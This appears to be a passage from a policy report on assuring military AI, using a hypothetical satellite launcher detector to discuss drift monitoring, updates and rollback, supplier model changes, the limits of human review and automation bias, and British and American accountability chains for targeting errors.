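Under the British directive, teams must monitor both a model's performance and its surroundings at an "appropriate" rate. When the model supports an important or risky decision, a subject expert should make extra checks on its output. The directive gives no numbers, which is common. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examines 37 British and EU assurance documents relevant to AI in public services. It finds that they expect testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

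A second analyst can monitor false alarms by re-examining a random sample of flagged tiles each week. Sampling unflagged tiles is a poor way to find misses, both in service and in an overnight check. An analyst who opened 1,000 of them a week would find a miss about once every 20 weeks, and only if the launcher was visible.

A more efficient check starts from launchers that people later confirm by other means, such as a report from the ground, a drone video or a captured document. The team looks back to see whether the detector flagged the right tile at the time. Suppose other sources confirm 20 launchers in a month and the detector missed four. A detector that finds 95% of launchers would miss four or more out of 20 only about 1.6% of the time, or about once in five years of monthly checks. The team should investigate, although one month is not proof. This sample is also biased, because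 it leaves out launchers hidden well enough to escape both the satellite and the other sources.

The team can tell whether a delivery forecast was right once the delivery arrives. It can check for some errors earlier by comparing forecasts with orders that are already late.

#### A drift statistic

Because true answers come slowly, teams also watch for changes in the inputs. One common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The team divides inputs into groups and compares each group's share in the test data (p) with its share now (q):

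PSI = the sum, over all groups, of (q − p) × ln(q ÷ p)

If the shares are the same, the index is zero, and it grows as they move apart. Suppose the team sorts tiles by background:

| Background | Share in the test data | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 70% | 50% | 0.067 |
| Scrub | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Trees | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |

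In credit scoring, where the index is widely used, analysts often treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. A careful team would investigate a result of 0.22 and find that the satellites are now photographing far more woodland, where the detector finds only 68% of launchers.

The index measures changes in the pictures, not the detector's errors. It would rise just as much if the extra woodland were in a nature reserve with no roads, where no launcher could go. It can also barely change while the detector fails. If the enemy moves all ten launchers from open ground to the trees, only ten tiles in 10,000 change group, and the index rises to about 0.00001. That is far too small to distinguish from ordinary daily variation, even though those ten tiles are the ones the commander cares about. A team could calculate the index for confirmed launchers alone, but with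 only 20 a month it would vary widely by chance.

Monitoring is less mature for agents, whose faults may lie in the sequence of steps they take. Richard and colleagues recommend running an agent many times on the same task with the same settings to learn how much its behaviour normally varies, then monitoring it in service for behaviour outside that range.

#### What should trigger action

The DoD manual requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new operational tests after a system enters service. For the detector, the triggers could include four misses among 20 confirmed launchers, a PSI above 0.25 for a week, a new satellite camera or a report of a new type of launcher. With too many triggers, staff might begin to ignore the alerts. Ten unrelated monthly checks, each with a 1.6% chance of a false alert, would produce at least one false alert in about one month out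 of seven.

Retraining is not always the right response to an alert. If the detector is missing launchers because the archive has stopped sending pictures from a renamed sensor, someone should repair the archive. Retraining can even make the detector worse. Analysts open only flagged tiles, so the newest labelled pictures mostly show the kind of launcher it already finds, and training on them would not help it find the ones it misses. The team needs to add pictures of launchers that other sources found to the training data.

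### Updates and rollback

After an update, the team must be able to tell exactly which version of the detector produced each flag. Version control means keeping a dated record of the model file, the threshold, the program that cuts images into tiles and the training data, so that the team can rebuild any earlier version. The record must cover more than the model file because changing the threshold or the tiling program also changes what the detector flags. The British directive requires controls on data as strict as those on the AI itself.

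In the ministry's AI Practitioner's Handbook (AIPH), a model card describes a model's purpose, performance, risks and limits. A system card covers the system around the model and is a "single source of truth" about system-level risks. Whittaker describes model cards as living documents and the handbook's assurance process as a cycle, with set routes for escalating problems from the development team to senior officers. A card helps only if someone updates it when the model changes. If version 4 goes into service with version 3's card, a commander may mistake the old sensitivity figure for the new one.

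The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, because a model can lose an old ability when it learns a new one, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose version 4 of the detector has learned to work in snow. On 200 summer launchers, version 3 found 190 and version 4 finds 191. Version 4 finds nine that version 3 missed, but misses eight that version 3 found. If seven of those eight stood beside orchards, troops near orchards are now in more danger. The team can see this only by comparing the two versions' results for each launcher.

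No team could collect enough launchers to repeat the full test after every weekly update. Testing the 95% claim in two provinces takes at least 118 launchers at separate sites, so weekly updates would require more than 6,000 fresh ones a year. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), where SDD stands for software-defined defence, similarly argues that certifying a system from scratch after every patch cannot keep pace with weekly updates. It recommends tools that add a dated assurance record with each patch, so that the certifying authority can see what changed and why. These records would help find the cause of a fault, but they do not prove that the old evidence still applies.

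A workable compromise is to run a standard set of images after every change and a full test only after larger ones, but people disagree about what counts as large. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises the American directive on autonomous weapons for not defining which updates are "substantial" enough to require new validation. The British directive requires fresh evidence after "substantive" changes to the system that hosts the AI, and gives new processors and operating systems as examples. For the detector, a new font on the map display is clearly a minor change, and new training data is clearly a major one. The effect on output is a better guide than the size of the edit, because changing a threshold alters only one number and involves no retraining, but can double the number of misses.

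Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a new one goes wrong. Under the DoD manual, testers are expected to support ways of reverting to earlier versions or safer modes. The team should practise rollback before a crisis, because the earlier version may no longer run on an updated operating system. It should also list every report that relied on the faulty version, since rollback does not remove a falsely detected launcher from a target list. Rollback helps if the update caused the fault. If the enemy has found a better camouflage net, the earlier version will probably miss the same launchers, and the team has to restrict or halt the detector instead.

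#### When nobody has changed the version

A system that remembers earlier work can change without an update. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that maintains a picture of the battlefield across changes of watch. It passes its own guesses to the next officer without distinguishing them from real observations. By the tenth watch, the agent's actions are influenced by a picture that did not exist when testers examined the agent. The software's version number has not changed, so no rule triggers a new test. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the earlier test results valid but remove the feature that made it useful.

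Rollback is harder as well. Restoring the agent to an earlier state removes false information it has since acquired, but also everything true it has learned in that time, and copies of the false information may remain in other agents. Where testers cannot produce evidence, Richard and colleagues propose setting conditions under which existing evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. An expiry date is crude, but it forces a new decision even when nobody has noticed a change.

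### When a supplier changes a hosted model

Suppose a headquarters summarises intelligence with a commercial language model that runs on the supplier's servers. The headquarters tested the model in March. In June the supplier replaces it, under the same product name, with a version that writes shorter summaries, which most customers like. The shorter summaries more often leave out a source's doubts, and the analysts have no reason to suspect that anything has changed.

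The March permission should not cover the June model, because the evidence behind it concerns different software. The British rule on testing updated AI makes no exception for updates by a supplier, and the UK Ministry of Defence expects the same confidence in AI from outside as in its own. But a team cannot test an update it does not know about. The directive advises that contracts should cover support throughout a model's life, including access to models and data. A contract for a hosted model could go further and require a fixed, dated version, written notice of changes, time to test the replacement, and continued access to the old version until testing ends. The notice should also cover changes to hidden instructions and content filters, since these can alter a summary even when the model stays the same.

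Some suppliers will refuse these terms, or will keep an old version available for only a few months. The headquarters can then run a fixed set of documents through the model every week and have experts grade the summaries. This catches large changes but is unreliable with a small set. Suppose the model normally makes a serious omission in 10% of summaries, and the headquarters raises an alert when ten or more of 50 summaries have one. About 2.5% of checks will then raise a false alert. If the omission rate doubles to 20%, a check will catch the change only 56% of the time. With 200 summaries and an alert at 29 or more, it would catch the change about 98% of the time, but experts would have to grade four times as many summaries.

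A ministry could avoid surprise updates by running a copy of the model on its own servers. It would miss improvements and security fixes until it chose to install them, and a model that isn't updated gradually becomes outdated on new vocabulary, places and weapons. An urgent security fix is the hardest case, because waiting for the tests and skipping them are both risky. The headquarters could install the fix at once, limit the model to low-risk work and restore the other uses after testing.

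British policy makes frequent model changes more likely. In the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff, the Defence Secretary and other leaders promised to buy AI faster, avoid dependence on single vendors and make the most advanced models available at every level of classification as soon as possible. They also plan to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". A fast general test could reject a clearly worse model within hours of an update. But the headquarters would need its own documents and graders to check whether the new version still reports a source's doubts, and would have to keep both ready for the next change.

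## When a human check is a real safeguard

Nearly every safeguard for the launcher detector depends on a person, such as the analyst who opens each flagged tile or the commander who decides how to interpret a road with no flags. These people do different jobs and can stop different errors, though official documents tend to call all of their work human oversight.

### Four kinds of oversight

A person can approve each output before it goes further, veto outputs that would otherwise go ahead, audit a sample, or set the limits within which others may use the model. These roles are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the person does nothing.

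| Kind of oversight | Example with the launcher detector | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | An analyst opens every flag and reports only the ones that look right | Nothing reaches the commander |
| Holding a veto | Flags appear on the commander's map after ten minutes unless an analyst removes them | Every flag reaches the commander |
| Auditing samples | A second analyst re-examines 100 flags each Friday | Errors continue and nobody learns how common they are |
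| Setting limits | The commander bars use in snow and requires a second source before any strike | Staff use the detector wherever the software lets them |

The design of a screen can turn an approval into a veto. Analysts who have an "accept all" button and ten minutes to clear 109 flags formally approve each one, but in practice they only remove the few that catch their eye. An audit on Friday may show that false alarms have doubled, but it comes too late for a convoy that set out on Monday. Only limits on how staff use the model's output deal directly with tiles that nobody opens, because a commander can forbid staff to treat an unflagged road as clear.

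Legislators sometimes treat different kinds of human check as equivalent. In July 2026 three members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would subject intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", an officer with a veto over 50 outputs a minute might satisfy that wording as well as one who studies and approves each target.

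### The argument for a reviewer

The usual case for a human check is that a fallible model is safe enough if a competent person reviews its output before anyone acts on it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The reviewer sees the model's errors.
2. The reviewer has evidence that does not come from the model.
3. The reviewer has the time and skill to weigh that evidence.
4. The reviewer has the authority to refuse the output.

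If all four conditions hold, the reviewer can stop the errors before they do harm. If each condition held for 90% of errors, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 66% of errors.

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, presents a similar but longer list from NATO research. Both work at the British defence ministry's research laboratory but do not speak for the ministry. They list six dimensions of human control, each a matter of degree: freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. They call control "nominal" when an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, and that person has too little time, understanding or power to affect the result.

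### Errors the reviewer never sees

On an average day the detector flags 9.5 launchers and 99.9 empty tiles. Suppose an analyst rejects 90% of the false flags and 5% of the true ones. The analyst then passes 9.5 × 0.95 = 9.0 true flags and 99.9 × 0.10 = 10.0 false ones. A tired analyst might reject only half of the false flags.

| Review | True flags passed | False flags passed | Share of passed flags that are right | Launchers missed in all |
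|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% | 0.5 |
| Alert analyst | 9.0 | 10.0 | 47% | 1.0 |
| Tired analyst | 9.0 | 50.0 | 15% | 1.0 |

The alert analyst removes 90 false alarms a day, a large improvement, although slightly more than half of the detections that reach the commander are still false. The analyst also dismisses a real launcher about every two days. The detector was already missing one every two days, so the review doubles the number of launchers missed.

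This review is therefore a safeguard against some harms but not others. It makes an attack on a lorry park much less likely, but it slightly increases the risk to a convoy sent down a road where nobody has reported a launcher.

The reviewer cannot catch the launchers the model missed, because those launchers are in tiles the model did not flag. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. They acknowledge that their experiment could measure only errors of commission.

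Somebody has to search the unflagged tiles to find the missed launchers. Searching all 10,000 is impractical, but a commander usually cares about some tiles more than others. If the road crosses 60 tiles and an analyst spends three minutes on each, the search takes three hours. The analyst should work without looking at the detector's flags, because this is a second search rather than a check of the detector's output.

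### Evidence from another source

An analyst who opens a flagged image tile sees the same picture that misled the model. That is often enough to catch the error, because a person who knows fuel lorries can recognise one, but a good plywood decoy may fool both the analyst and the model.

A second analyst may be fooled by many of the same false flags, because the ten a day that get past the first are probably the ones that look most like launchers. If the second analyst rejects only half of them, five remain. If the second had the same error rates but made errors independently of the first, only one false flag a day would get past both, along with 8.6 true ones. A heat-sensing camera might do better than either analyst, since a plywood launcher has no warm engine.

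When teams list an operator's other sources, as the British directive advises, they should also identify where each one came from, because sources that seem separate can share an origin. For example, a map entry copied from last week's flags adds no new evidence, but a patrol that inspects the site does, even if a flag prompted the visit.

According to Axios, the House bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This is better than only requiring approval, but a non-AI source may not be independent. A staff officer's note based on the flagged tile adds no new evidence, even though it comes from a human, while a radar image analysed by a different model could add a good deal. The human source may also be out of date. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) attributes part of the problem to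 military workflows that depend on incomplete, outdated or badly maintained data.

A reviewer checking text may have no evidence beyond the text itself. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI in that field. The review found only one directly relevant result, in which expert reviewers judged deceptive reports on cyber threats to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones. The result is weak because there were only ten reviewers, but it is plausible, since a well-written false report need not contain any sign that it is false. Somebody who checks an AI summary therefore needs the source documents and time to read them.

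### Time and skill

Reviewing 109 flags at three minutes each takes about five and a half hours. An analyst who has one hour can give each flag 33 seconds.

Commanders value AI partly because it saves time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American war in Iran, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Opinio Juris argues that such tools shorten the time for decisions because they generate, filter and rank information about targets so quickly. Just Security adds that operators of opaque systems can find it hard to tell when the output is unreliable, particularly at greater speed and scale.

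A large number of targets does not by itself prove that the review was hasty. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 170 hours of work a day, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could probably provide. Extra staff help less when a launcher will drive away in ten minutes and the second source needs an hour to report. The commander then has to choose between missing the launcher and striking without the second source.

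Skill is harder to judge, because reviewers who catch a model's obvious errors may miss its subtle ones. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this with face recognition in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. The US Department of Homeland Security, which had an interest in the technology, funded the study. The researchers took four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and found pairs of photographs of different people that each algorithm would wrongly match at looser or stricter settings. Then 801 untrained volunteers each judged 12 pairs, nine of different people and three of the same person, with no time limit.

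The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest setting and 21% of those from the strictest. A strict algorithm makes fewer false matches, but those that remain are between people who look very much alike. At the strictest setting the choice of algorithm also mattered, even though the four had performed about equally well without a human.

The strict setting is still safer overall because it produces roughly a hundredth as many false matches as the loose one. Even if reviewers accept two and a half times the share of them, about one-fortieth as many get through. But it would be a mistake to measure a reviewer on easy errors and assume the same performance after engineers improve the model. Suppose they cut the launcher detector's false alarms from 100 a day to ten. An analyst who rejected 90% of the original false alarms might reject only 75% of the remaining ones,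 so 2.5 a day would get through instead of the expected one.

The volunteers also recognised only 67% of the true matches. Most of the pairs they saw were of different people, which may have made them too ready to answer "different". The launcher analyst may become too ready to reject flags for the same reason, since nine in ten are false. The volunteers were not professionals and the photographs were of high quality, so the percentages will not carry over to satellite images. Even so, a stricter model will probably still leave errors that are harder to spot.

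### Automation bias in experiments

Even a skilled reviewer who has other evidence may fail to use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have led the reviewer to reject it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

Over-reliance on automation and aversion to it have both contributed to military accidents. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries helped cause two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute these partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of aversion, in which a crew under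 extreme stress rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft.

Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on the subject in 2022, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those with the most. Many more people now have some experience of AI, so a sample today would probably have a different mix of the three groups.

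*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader review, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people or AI alone. The losses appeared mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options, which is what a launcher analyst does. Adding a person tended to lower performance where the AI alone was better, while adding AI tended to raise it where people alone were better.

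These experiments date from 2020 to 2023. Models have improved greatly since, so they now outperform humans on more tasks. Reviewers can still be useful on those tasks because average performance is not all that matters. For example, a commander may reasonably accept a few more missed launchers in return for fewer strikes on lorry parks.

#### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were also no older than 25 and had been to university. Participants learned to tell aircraft apart by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. In each of ten rounds they had seven or ten seconds to give a first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human, whether it was right, and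 whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in testing.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These figures include rounds in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people switched after wrong advice. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

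The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds. This figure is less informative than it looks, because the cadets' total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice. The rejections therefore probably include rounds in which correct advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change.

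The cadets' better result may come from their training, as the researchers suggest, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and took the test three years later. They were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against the public's 52%, where guessing would give 50%. The adjustment accounts for practice scores and AI background, but not for other differences between future officers and civilian students. The experiment also did not test experienced analysts working a night shift.

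Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested, and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible in ordinary life, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A headquarters that trains officers to trust well-tested systems therefore has to make sure the reported test results are sound, because an inflated score will also weaken the human check.

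### The authority to refuse

The commander in the British teaching case had the authority to refuse but no reason to use it. The reverse also happens. Suppose a sergeant recognises a flagged launcher as plywood, but only a colonel can remove an entry from the target list, and the colonel is asleep. The launcher stays on the list even though the sergeant has the evidence and skill to catch the error.

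Less formal obstacles can have the same effect. If accepting a flag takes one click and refusing it takes a written explanation, a busy analyst will accept more flags. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. Leaving a machine's entry on a list can feel like inaction, so an analyst may expect more blame for removing a real launcher than for leaving a false one, unless the commander has made clear that both are errors.

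Sometimes the organisation causes the over-reliance. If senior leaders write standard procedures instructing staff to trust a model more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues place the fault with those leaders. A reviewer who cannot reject a model's output fits what Boardman and McNeish call a "moral crumple zone", a person whose main function is to absorb blame, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

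### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. People mostly cannot perform the checks the policies expect of them. Because the policies assume they can, governments can adopt flawed tools that they could not otherwise have justified. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the person doing the check rather than on those who chose the tool.

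This could happen in British defence, where risk ratings assume that safeguards work as intended. A team could write "an analyst reviews every flag" in its assessment and get a moderate rating instead of a major one. The team would then avoid review by a defence-wide body, even though nobody had measured how many false flags the analyst catches.

Removing the reviewer would make things worse, since an alert analyst stops 90 of 100 false alarms. But Green compares using the tool with not using it, or with using it for something less dangerous. The ten false launchers a day that the analyst misses may be tolerable for choosing where to point another camera but intolerable for choosing what to bomb.

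Another reply is that people can learn to review better. The West Point results offer some support for this, though cadets still followed wrong advice in about one case in 12, even with pictures clear enough to check. A further reason to keep a person, which has little to do with error rates, is that they may notice something nobody thought to specify, such as children playing beside a real launcher. The strike should not go ahead in that case, even though the model has done its job correctly. This works only if the reviewer can see the children, and an image tile that is two hours old will not show them.

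Green would keep people in the process, but he would have agencies justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before adopting the algorithm. Public review is difficult for a classified detector, though a parliamentary committee with clearance could do some of it. A team can get evidence about the reviewers much more easily, because it can test analysts as well as models. The objection is strong when nobody has measured a reviewer's performance, but much weaker when the reviewer has a good record of catching realistic errors.

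### Context-appropriate human involvement

The UK Ministry of Defence seeks "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout a system's life. Its policy does not require a person to approve every output. For each agreed use, teams must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible, and they must re-examine both if the use changes.

Boardman and McNeish explain that live supervision is sometimes impossible because an enemy may jam communications, an incoming missile may leave too little time, or there may be too many systems or too much data for anyone to follow. In these cases, people have to control the system beforehand by setting limits on where and when it operates and what it does, and conditions under which it must stop. This requires them to foresee legal and moral problems that a person supervising live could have dealt with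 as they arose.

For the launcher detector, human involvement over the system's whole life would begin with the commander deciding how many misses are tolerable. Engineers would then design a map that marks snowy areas as "not assessed", testers would watch analysts use it, and the headquarters would restrict what a flag may lead to. Once the system was in service, analysts would review flags, and after a mistake somebody would investigate and change the limits or the training. Many of these decisions affect more tiles than any single reviewer does. For example, a commander's rule that no strike may rest on satellite images alone would cover every flag, including those a tired analyst accepts.

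When people are involved at every stage, a team may use that as a reason to accept weak control at the point of use. It could point to its design workshop, legal review and training course and still have nobody who can stop a false launcher detection during operations. The ministry partly guards against this by requiring the account of human involvement for each context of use, not only for the system in general. A useful account would name the error that each person is supposed to stop.

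#### Dividing the work and training people

The directive largely lets project teams decide how to divide tasks between people and machines, but it requires them to identify every group that interacts with the AI and work out how much each group needs to understand. They must also analyse the impact on people separately for each mode of operation, taking into account that more autonomy usually leaves less room for human decisions.

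With the launcher detector, a sensible division of work would have the model search the 10,000 tiles, which no analyst could do in a day. An analyst would then judge the flagged vehicles, and an officer with access to other sources would decide whether a road is safe. Having the model search, rank and recommend while one person clicks through the result would be a poor division, because that person would have to find errors in three steps after seeing only the last.

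Each of the ministry's large budget-holding organisations has a nominated person who must ensure that everyone working with AI is suitably qualified and experienced. That person must consult the organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who must ensure that AI governance is in place. The Defence AI Centre coordinates training requirements. The ministry says staff should take the available basic online courses alongside training for their role.

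The second part of that advice matters because Horowitz and Kahn found the most over-reliance among people with a little knowledge of AI, so a short general course could leave some reviewers more trusting than before. This is only a possibility, since they compared different people and did not measure the effect of a course. Still, an analyst would probably learn more from an afternoon reviewing 200 of the detector's past errors than from a lecture on neural networks.

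### Judging first and planting errors

Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's can reduce automation bias. Both recent experiments did something similar. The cadets answered before they received advice, and the volunteers who compared faces never saw the algorithm's decision. Results may be worse for analysts whose first view of an image includes the model's red box around a supposed launcher.

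If analysts receive only flagged tiles, they know the detector flagged each one, even when its box is hidden. The headquarters could mix 110 flagged tiles with 110 random unflagged ones, so that analysts have to judge each picture without knowing whether the detector flagged it. This would double the daily review from about five and a half hours to 11, which is within the 20 hours the analysts have. It would not find many misses, since the 110 unflagged tiles would contain one only about twice a year.

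Explanations from the model are a less reliable remedy. According to the research that Kahn and colleagues review, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Colouring the part of the tile that influenced the detector might help an analyst notice that the detector reacted to a concrete pad, but it might also make the flag look more convincing.

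A headquarters can also plant known errors among the flags and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security managers do something similar with images of weapons on X-ray screens. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, because earlier research found more automation bias with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

The planted tiles should include the detector's own past false alarms, since empty fields would be too easy. They should also include real launchers, to show how many correct flags the analysts reject. If an analyst rejects 18 of 20 planted false alarms, the best estimate of the catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. With 180 of 200, the range narrows to 85% to 94%. Software must remove the planted tiles after the review, and someone must check that it does, or a test image could end up on a target list.

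The share of flags that analysts accept is a warning sign that is easier to measure. The alert analyst accepts about 17% of flags and the tired one about 54%. If the share rises from 17% to 40% during a night shift, either the number of launchers has risen sharply or the analysts are tired and need a rest.

### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, partly because of their speed (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The war with Iran, including a deadly strike on a school in Minab, had already drawn attention to American use of AI in targeting.

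The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held the hearing. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, but none from the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, mentions the group's more than a decade of research and advocacy on what happens when people lose meaningful control over the use of force.

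The department says that people remain in charge. According to Chatham House, Admiral Cooper said in March that humans would always make the final decision on whether and when to shoot. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In June the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law does not clearly prevent AI-enabled weapons from attacking people without real human control.

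The directive also fits decision support poorly because it concerns weapons. A House proposal in June would have the department write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own provisions the same month. In them, it stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility but also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

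Cooper's assurance and the witnesses' warning can both be true, because a human may make every final decision and still lack the time or independent evidence to catch the model's errors. The department could answer much of the criticism with figures that need not reveal any target, such as the time reviewers spend on each AI-generated candidate and the share of planted errors they catch.

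## Who is accountable for an error

Even when a human makes the final decision on every strike, it may be hard to determine who should answer for a mistaken one. The person making the decision relies on the people who labelled the images, tested the detector and decided where to use it, and any of them may have contributed to the mistake.

Suppose the launcher detector flags a fuel lorry as a launcher and an analyst accepts the flag. A commander approves the target, an aircraft bombs the lorry park, and six drivers die. A newspaper might call any of several people "responsible", and could mean four different things by it.

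A person causes an error by doing or omitting something without which it would not have happened. For example, a trainee who labelled fuel lorries as launchers may have helped cause a model's error. A person is responsible for a task if it is their job to do it, as a data scientist might have been responsible for getting the trainee's labels checked. The person accountable for the outcome has to explain it and bear the consequences, and may be a senior official who never saw a label. A person is legally liable if a court can order them to pay compensation or impose a criminal penalty on them.

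A manager who delegates a task usually remains accountable for the result. Legal liability depends on separate rules. An English employer can be liable for an employee's negligence even if the employer took every care, whereas a criminal conviction normally requires a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. A state can therefore be legally responsible for an unlawful attack by its forces even if no individual has committed a crime.

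### The British chain

The four review roles cover only the quality of the analysis. Other people are accountable for the project, safety, public money and how an organisation governs its AI.

| Role | What this person answers for | A fair question after the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The method, the data and the stated limitations | Who checked the trainee's labels? |
| Assurer | The independent check | Did you relabel a sample of the test tiles? |
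| Approver | Whether the checking was adequate | Which entries in the logs were still open when you signed? |
| Commissioner | The question, and use of the answer within its limits | Did you tell the team that flags could lead to strikes? |
| Senior responsible owner (SRO) | Whether the project delivers what it promised at an acceptable risk | Did you refer the risk to someone senior enough to accept it? |
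| Duty holder | Keeping the risk to life from a military activity tolerable | Did you know that the activity depended on this detector? |
| Accounting officer | The proper use of public money | Did the ministry have a working system for checking its important models? |
| RAISO | Whether the organisation has AI governance in place | How could an analyst report a bad flag, and to whom? |

The accounting officer is the ministry's top civil servant and answers personally to Parliament. Macpherson's review recommended that accounting officers confirm each year that their departments have a quality assurance framework and use it for all business-critical models. The senior responsible owners (SROs) of the government's largest projects also answer directly to parliamentary committees.

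The ministry introduced duty holders for military flying after Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry into a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Duty holders are mainly concerned with accidents. A duty holder for flying would answer for a crash on the way to the lorry park, but not necessarily for the decision to target it. The officer who approved the target answers for that decision through the military chain of command.

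#### What a RAISO does

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), Responsible AI Senior Officers (RAISOs) make sure that their organisations have the processes, policies and escalation routes to apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI. They delegate particular issues to experts, oversee training and encourage a change of culture, but they do not answer for everything that AI does. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, each have a RAISO.

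RAISOs do not build, test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for assuring or deploying a particular system. Most risks stay with local teams, and SROs escalate the more serious ones. After the strike on the lorry park, the RAISO would therefore have to explain why analysts had no way to report bad flags, if that was the case, but would not have to explain why the detector mistook a lorry for a launcher.

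Each RAISO submits a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance about the organisation's compliance with the ministry's AI policies, which must be based on evidence that an auditor could check. The Ministry of Defence's overview of the 2025 statements covers the place of AI in each organisation's strategy, who governs it, staff skills and training, support for the RAISO, and the handling of risk. Because a statement describes the organisation as a whole, it can be accurate and reassuring even while a headquarters misuses one detector.

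The UK Ministry of Defence bases its policy on meaningful human control, "and therefore human responsibility and accountability", but leaves each organisation to work out the right accountabilities for itself. The directive requires an account of who is ultimately responsible for each use of a system, which is important when there are so many roles. If the account names only a team or a committee, the eight people in the table can each answer their own question satisfactorily while nobody is left to explain the strike as a whole.

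### The American chain

In the United States, a programme manager is accountable for a system's cost, schedule and performance. For the launcher detector, that includes planning the tests and making sure units learn its known limits. The test authority is usually the operational test agency of the Army, Navy or Air Force. For major programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whom the Senate confirms, also reports to Congress. Testers are accountable for the quality and honesty of their evidence, but not for someone else's decision to field a system against their advice.

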